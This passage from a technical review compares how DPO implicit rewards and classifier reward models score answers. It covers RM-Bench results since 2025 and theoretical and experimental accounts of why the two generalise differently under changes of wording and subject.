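The classifier's scores added 3.8 points to the first DPO model, while the implicit reward's scores added 1.0. This is a more practical test than accuracy on fixed pairs because both the prompts and the policy's answers change during training. However, it covers only one small model, and the published win rates have no error bars.

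Implicit rewards can produce larger gains. The bootstrapping study used a length correction and some of the original preference data to gain more than eight points. The algorithm that Lin and colleagues describe includes neither, so a fair comparison might give the implicit reward a length correction. The eight-point gain is over the starting DPO models, so it doesn't show that the implicit reward beats a classifier.

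Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used a related reward for math and coding in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, a method known as PRIME. They calculated a log-ratio for each token, which gave the policy feedback throughout its answer. The model behind these rewards was trained on whether final answers were correct and was updated as the policy changed. Starting from a 7B math model, PRIME raised average results on reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the model before reinforcement learning. The main comparison was with rewards for the final answer alone. The results therefore support using the log-ratio as a reward, but they provide little evidence about a scorer trained once with DPO on preference pairs.

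### RM-Bench scores since 2025

The best score in the original RM-Bench ranking was 70.1%. Later models have passed it by more than 20 points, and the leaders include both classifiers and models that write out their reasoning before judging.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight classifiers using only the Bradley-Terry loss. Their advance was in the data. People checked a small set of preference pairs using search engines and other tools, language models labelled more pairs using those examples as a guide, and reward models then filtered a much larger collection. This produced 26 million pairs, more than 400 times as many as the largest datasets in the RM-Bench comparison. Even the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 74.4% on RM-Bench.

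Judges that reason in text before choosing an answer, as DeepSeek-R1 does, are often called generative reward models. Developers can prompt a general language model to do this or train one for the task. The judge in *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also consults stored criteria and checklists and runs tools such as a code checker. The scores below come from that paper's June 2026 comparison, except for the 2024 DPO result and DeepSeek-R1's score. Liu and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1's score on the RM-Bench project page.

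| Type of scorer | Model | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 |
| Judge with criteria and tools | Skill-RM (Qwen3.5-27B) | 91.5 |
| General model prompted as a judge | Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 |
| Judge with written scoring criteria | Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B | 88.1 |
| Model trained to reason before judging | RationaleRM-Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.1 |
| Model trained to reason before judging | RRM-32B | 85.4 |
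| General reasoning model prompted as a judge | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.3 |
| Best DPO implicit reward in the 2024 ranking | SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 64.8 |

The Skill-RM comparison includes no newer DPO implicit reward. Another version of the top classifier may be even stronger, since Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects benchmark scores, lists it at 96%. Researchers still use RM-Bench, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* used it in November 2026.

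DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.2% on Hard pairs, well above the 2024 record of 69.6% set by the HH-RLHF DPO model. Its score didn't depend on favouring plain answers, as that model's did. Its accuracy in math and code was almost the same on Hard pairs as overall. In chat, its accuracy fell from 84.2% overall to 72.6% on Hard pairs, so style still caused errors there.

DPO is still used to train judges that give written verdicts. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected eight written judgments of each answer pair, ranked them by whether the verdict was correct and how well the reasons supported it, and used DPO to train a judge on the better ones. Their 8B judge scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5% for a version trained only on whether verdicts were correct. The judge compares answers through its written verdict, not its implicit reward.

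Scores from different teams are only roughly comparable. Sun and colleagues list Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 61.0% on RM-Bench, while the Skill-RM comparison lists it at 74.5%. The base model also affects scores. Of two Skywork classifiers with the same size and training data, the one built on Qwen3 scores 82.6% and the one built on Llama 3.1 scores 92.8%. That ten-point difference is about twice DPO's largest average lead over a classifier in the original comparison.

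A high RM-Bench score doesn't guarantee good results on other benchmarks. On RMGAP, the Qwen3 version beats the Llama version, 70.0% to 68.0%. Chen and colleagues also report results on IF-RewardBench, which tests how well a scorer ranks answers by whether they follow instructions. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the correct ranking, and 0 means no relationship. The Llama classifier, which ranks first in the table above, scored 0.13, while Qwen3.5-27B as a plain judge scored 0.41 and Skill-RM scored 0.52.

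## Why the two kinds of reward may generalise differently

Classifiers and DPO models can share their starting model, data and loss, yet classifiers usually do better on new data. Researchers have proposed two main reasons for this. One is that a DPO model has the harder task, because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The other is that its score depends too much on the exact words of an answer.

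### Recognising a good answer and writing one

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as in sudoku. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to preference training in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They asked why reinforcement learning with a classifier tends to produce better policies than DPO, even though the classifier has no information about human preferences beyond what the training pairs contain.

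They first proved that the two methods produce the same policy if the classifier and the implicit reward can express the same set of scoring functions and training finds the best one. They then trained three kinds of scorer on a summarisation task, using the same data and starting model. The classifier was the most accurate on held-out pairs, followed by a model that used its log-probability as the score, with no reference model in training or scoring. The DPO implicit reward was the least accurate. The order was the same when they used the scorers to pick the best of many summaries.

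This result counts against Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the reference model gives DPO its advantage. They removed the reference model only at scoring time, from models trained with it. Swamy and colleagues trained separate models without it, which better tests its contribution, and accuracy went up.

Swamy and colleagues explain the classifier's lead by arguing that a fairly simple rule may be enough to judge a summary, while writing the best one requires a good choice at every word. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions. Finding the best policy for a reward is a reinforcement learning problem, and DPO has to learn the solution directly from the preference pairs.

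They tested this by making writing about as easy as judging. When summaries were only two words long, further training with the classifier's scores raised the DPO policy's win rate by only about one percentage point, while full-length summaries showed clear gains. There was also no gain when quality was measured by word overlap with a human-written summary, because a judge has to know that summary to score others against it and could therefore copy it. Both results fit the explanation, but they measure how well the policies write and don't show whether the accuracy gap between the two scorers closes.

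Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward can score correct answers above incorrect ones even if the model almost never writes the correct ones. The reward depends on how much an answer's probability differs from its probability under the reference model, not on how high it is. Suppose the reference model gives a correct and an incorrect answer a probability of one in a trillion each. If training doubles the first probability and leaves the second unchanged, the correct answer gets the higher reward, but the model will still almost never write it.

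Their Theorem 1 shows more generally that a model can exist whose implicit reward scores every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one, while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of no more than e^(δ/β). With β = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, that limit is about 22,000, which would raise a probability of one in a trillion to about one in 45 million. The theorem does not show that training will find such a model.

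To see whether training does find one, they used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every large network. They trained a classifier and an implicit reward from the one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 1,000 ten-point networks, each with a valid and an invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward's accuracy was 0.993 and the classifier's was 0.980. When asked to write a route for each network, the DPO-trained models produced no correct routes.

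So a DPO model can score responses accurately without learning to generate good ones. The experiment is weaker evidence against the claim that implicit rewards need more data, because a puzzle with exact answers may not resemble human preferences. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating good responses may help explain why reinforcement learning produces better policies than DPO. They reject it only as an explanation for the difference in scoring accuracy.

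### How one training step changes the scores

Their own explanation starts with a single training step on one preference pair and asks how the step changes the score of a new answer. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that the hidden states stay fixed and that training changes only the final layer. For a classifier, the change is

change in score = η · g · ⟨h(new), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩

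Here h is the hidden state after the whole prompt and answer, and η is the learning rate. The factor g = σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)) is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The angle brackets mean an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. The new answer's score rises if its hidden state is more closely aligned with that of the chosen answer than with that of the rejected one. Hidden states capture much of a text's meaning, so what a classifier learns from one answer can carry over to another with entirely different words.

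For an implicit reward, the formula compares every token of the new answer with every token of the training answers. Each comparison multiplies the inner product of the hidden states just before the two tokens by a coefficient ρ, which lies between −2 and 2:

ρ = same − π(new token | training context) − π(training token | new context) + overlap

The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The next two are the probabilities of each token in the other's context. To calculate the overlap, multiply each vocabulary word's probabilities in the two contexts and add up the products. Comparisons with the chosen answer count positively and those with the rejected answer negatively.

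Suppose the chosen answer says "yes" and the new answer says "certainly" in a similar context. In both places, the model gives each word a probability of 40% and spreads the rest thinly over many others, so the overlap is about 0.32. If the new answer also said "yes", ρ would be 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.52. For "certainly", ρ is −0.48. Training that rewards "yes" therefore lowers the score of "certainly", because raising the probability of one word leaves less for the other. Similarly, a new answer's score can rise when it expresses the meaning of a rejected answer in different words.

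Theorem 2 covers an extreme case in which every answer is one token long, the hidden states are fixed, and both scorers can fit the training data perfectly. On test answers whose tokens never appeared in the training answers, the implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 50% throughout training. Training changes only the output weights for tokens in the training answers, so the ratio between the probabilities of two new tokens stays the same, and their implicit rewards tie. The classifier can still rank these answers correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones in a consistent direction.

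The theorem shows how two scorers can fit the same data equally well but generalise very differently. It doesn't imply that implicit rewards fail in ordinary use, because real answers contain many tokens and share most of their vocabulary with the training data.

### Changes of wording and changes of subject

Razin and colleagues first tested the explanation on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Chosen answers agreed, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and rejected answers disagreed. Both kinds of reward reached 100% accuracy on these answers, including for new prompts. The researchers then swapped in paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly". The classifiers stayed at 100%, while the implicit rewards fell to about 2%. This is far below chance because the implicit rewards almost always ranked the rejected answer above the chosen one, as expected when ρ is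 negative. The training set had only 80 prompts and a few fixed answers, which makes this an unusually harsh test.

They also trained both kinds of scorer on more realistic data, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and using three random seeds. They trained one set of scorers on 2,000 UltraFeedback chat pairs and the other on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of math problems. They tested the chat-trained scorers on a change of wording by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French or Spanish, and on a change of subject by using math and code. They tested the math-trained scorers on a change of wording with a second math test set, and on a change of subject with chat and code.

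| Training data | Test | Classifier accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy | Classifier margin | Implicit reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind of data | 75.2 | 64.6 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Chat | Changed wording | 66.5 | 60.2 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Chat | Changed subject | 62.1 | 72.0 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Math | Same kind of data | 97.1 | 97.2 | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| Math | Changed wording | 98.8 | 51.5 | 1.67 | 1.04 |
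| Math | Changed subject | 50.5 | 51.7 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The classifiers did better when the wording changed, and the implicit rewards matched or beat them on average when the subject changed. Results for a change of subject varied widely between tests, though. After chat training, the implicit reward led by 22.4 points on RewardBench's math questions and 7.6 on its code questions, but the two methods tied on RewardMATH. After math training, it led by 13.6 points on code and trailed by 0.9 to 3.4 points on the chat tests, where both methods scored below 50%. The theory explains why changes of wording hurt implicit rewards, but not why they did so well on code. Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

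The margin is the average absolute gap between the scores of two answers, divided by the standard deviation of the model's scores to make models comparable. Classifiers had larger margins in all six rows, which can help in reinforcement learning. But the measure ignores which answer scored higher. On RewardBench's math questions, the chat-trained classifiers had a slightly larger margin than the implicit rewards but were only 51.3% accurate, so many of their large gaps favoured the wrong answer.

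In a further test with Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier that averaged the hidden states over the whole answer behaved much like the standard one, so the difference doesn't come from using intermediate tokens. In another test with the same model, an implicit reward without a reference model still showed the usual pattern. Given this and the summarisation results, the reference model is unlikely to explain DPO's lead on RM-Bench.

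### Applying the explanation to RM-Bench

DPO models' gains on RM-Bench were largest in chat. An advantage under changes of subject would not explain this, because most of the Tulu models' preference data was general conversation. All eight models were close to guessing in math and code, so an advantage there might not have been visible. The DPO model that Zhou and Li tested also did no better outside chat, with a pairwise accuracy of 56.4% in chat and 54.1% in reasoning.

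Changes of wording don't explain the result either. RM-Bench's answers were probably worded differently from the training answers, but if that mattered most, the classifiers should have scored higher than the DPO rewards.

Differences in training may matter more. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of scorer for five passes over the data and checked that they fitted it about equally well, ranking more than 99% of training pairs correctly. The Tulu classifiers had only one pass, while the DPO models had three, so the classifiers may have fitted their data less well.

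The experiments by Razin and colleagues may exaggerate the classifier's advantage. Their classifiers led by 10.6 points on new UltraFeedback pairs, whereas those of Lin and colleagues led by an average of only 1.7 on the same dataset. Razin and colleagues trained repeatedly on just 2,000 pairs, which might be especially bad for implicit rewards because DPO can memorise noise that a classifier doesn't.

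Sensitivity to individual tokens could also be an advantage on RM-Bench, where a small error may decide which answer is right. The implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios, one for each token (*TLRS-DPO*, 2026). If two answers are identical up to an error, their log-ratios up to that point cancel in the comparison, so the difference in reward comes entirely from the wrong word and the text after it. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the false answer has "entanglement" where the true one has "superposition". A classifier can use this difference in wording only if it still affects the hidden state at the end of the answer, and the reward model in that example gave the two answers nearly the same score.

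This is an untested conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt it. The log-ratio subtracts the reference model's preference for the correct word, so it isn't enough for the model to have favoured that word before preference training. The training must have raised the probability of the correct word relative to the wrong one, and the training data may have contained no relevant examples. The scores of individual tokens may also be unreliable. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes a similar problem with a related reward, where developers train it to score only complete answers but then use it to score partial ones. Many RM-Bench pairs also differ by more than one word, as the length differences in chat show.

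To test the conjecture, one could score pairs of answers that differ by a single wrong word, then paraphrase both answers independently and score them again. If token sensitivity explains DPO's lead, the lead should be large on the original pairs and shrink on the paraphrases.

### When DPO and reinforcement learning coincide

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO matches reinforcement learning only if the reference model doesn't favour rejected answers too strongly. Their condition, which must hold for every training pair, is

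log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected) > −[r(chosen) − r(rejected)] / β

Here r is the true reward. When the condition holds, the optimal policy from reinforcement learning gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Yang and colleagues argue that when it fails, the two methods have different objectives. DPO rewards any improvement over the reference model, so a policy can lower its loss while remaining more likely to write the rejected answer than the chosen one.

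The earlier example of a long correct answer and a short wrong one violates this condition. The reference model's log-probabilities were −304 and −43, so with β = 0.1 the true rewards would have to differ by more than 26.1 to satisfy it. After training, the policy was still far more likely to write the wrong answer, but the implicit reward ranked the pair correctly. When the chosen answer is much longer, the condition will often fail like this without making the implicit reward rank the pair wrongly.

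The claim that the two methods then have different goals is also questionable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal policy from reinforcement learning would prefer the rejected answer too. Deriving the implicit reward doesn't require their condition. With unlimited data that follows the Bradley-Terry model, that same optimal policy minimises the DPO loss. The condition therefore shows when a policy may keep preferring a rejected answer, rather than when the ideal solutions of the two methods differ.

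Their remedy adds a margin to the DPO loss that pushes the policy to prefer the chosen answer outright. With Llama 3 8B, it raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 28.9% to 32.6%. The win rate measures the quality of the answers the model writes, so it doesn't show whether the model's implicit reward got better at judging other models' answers.
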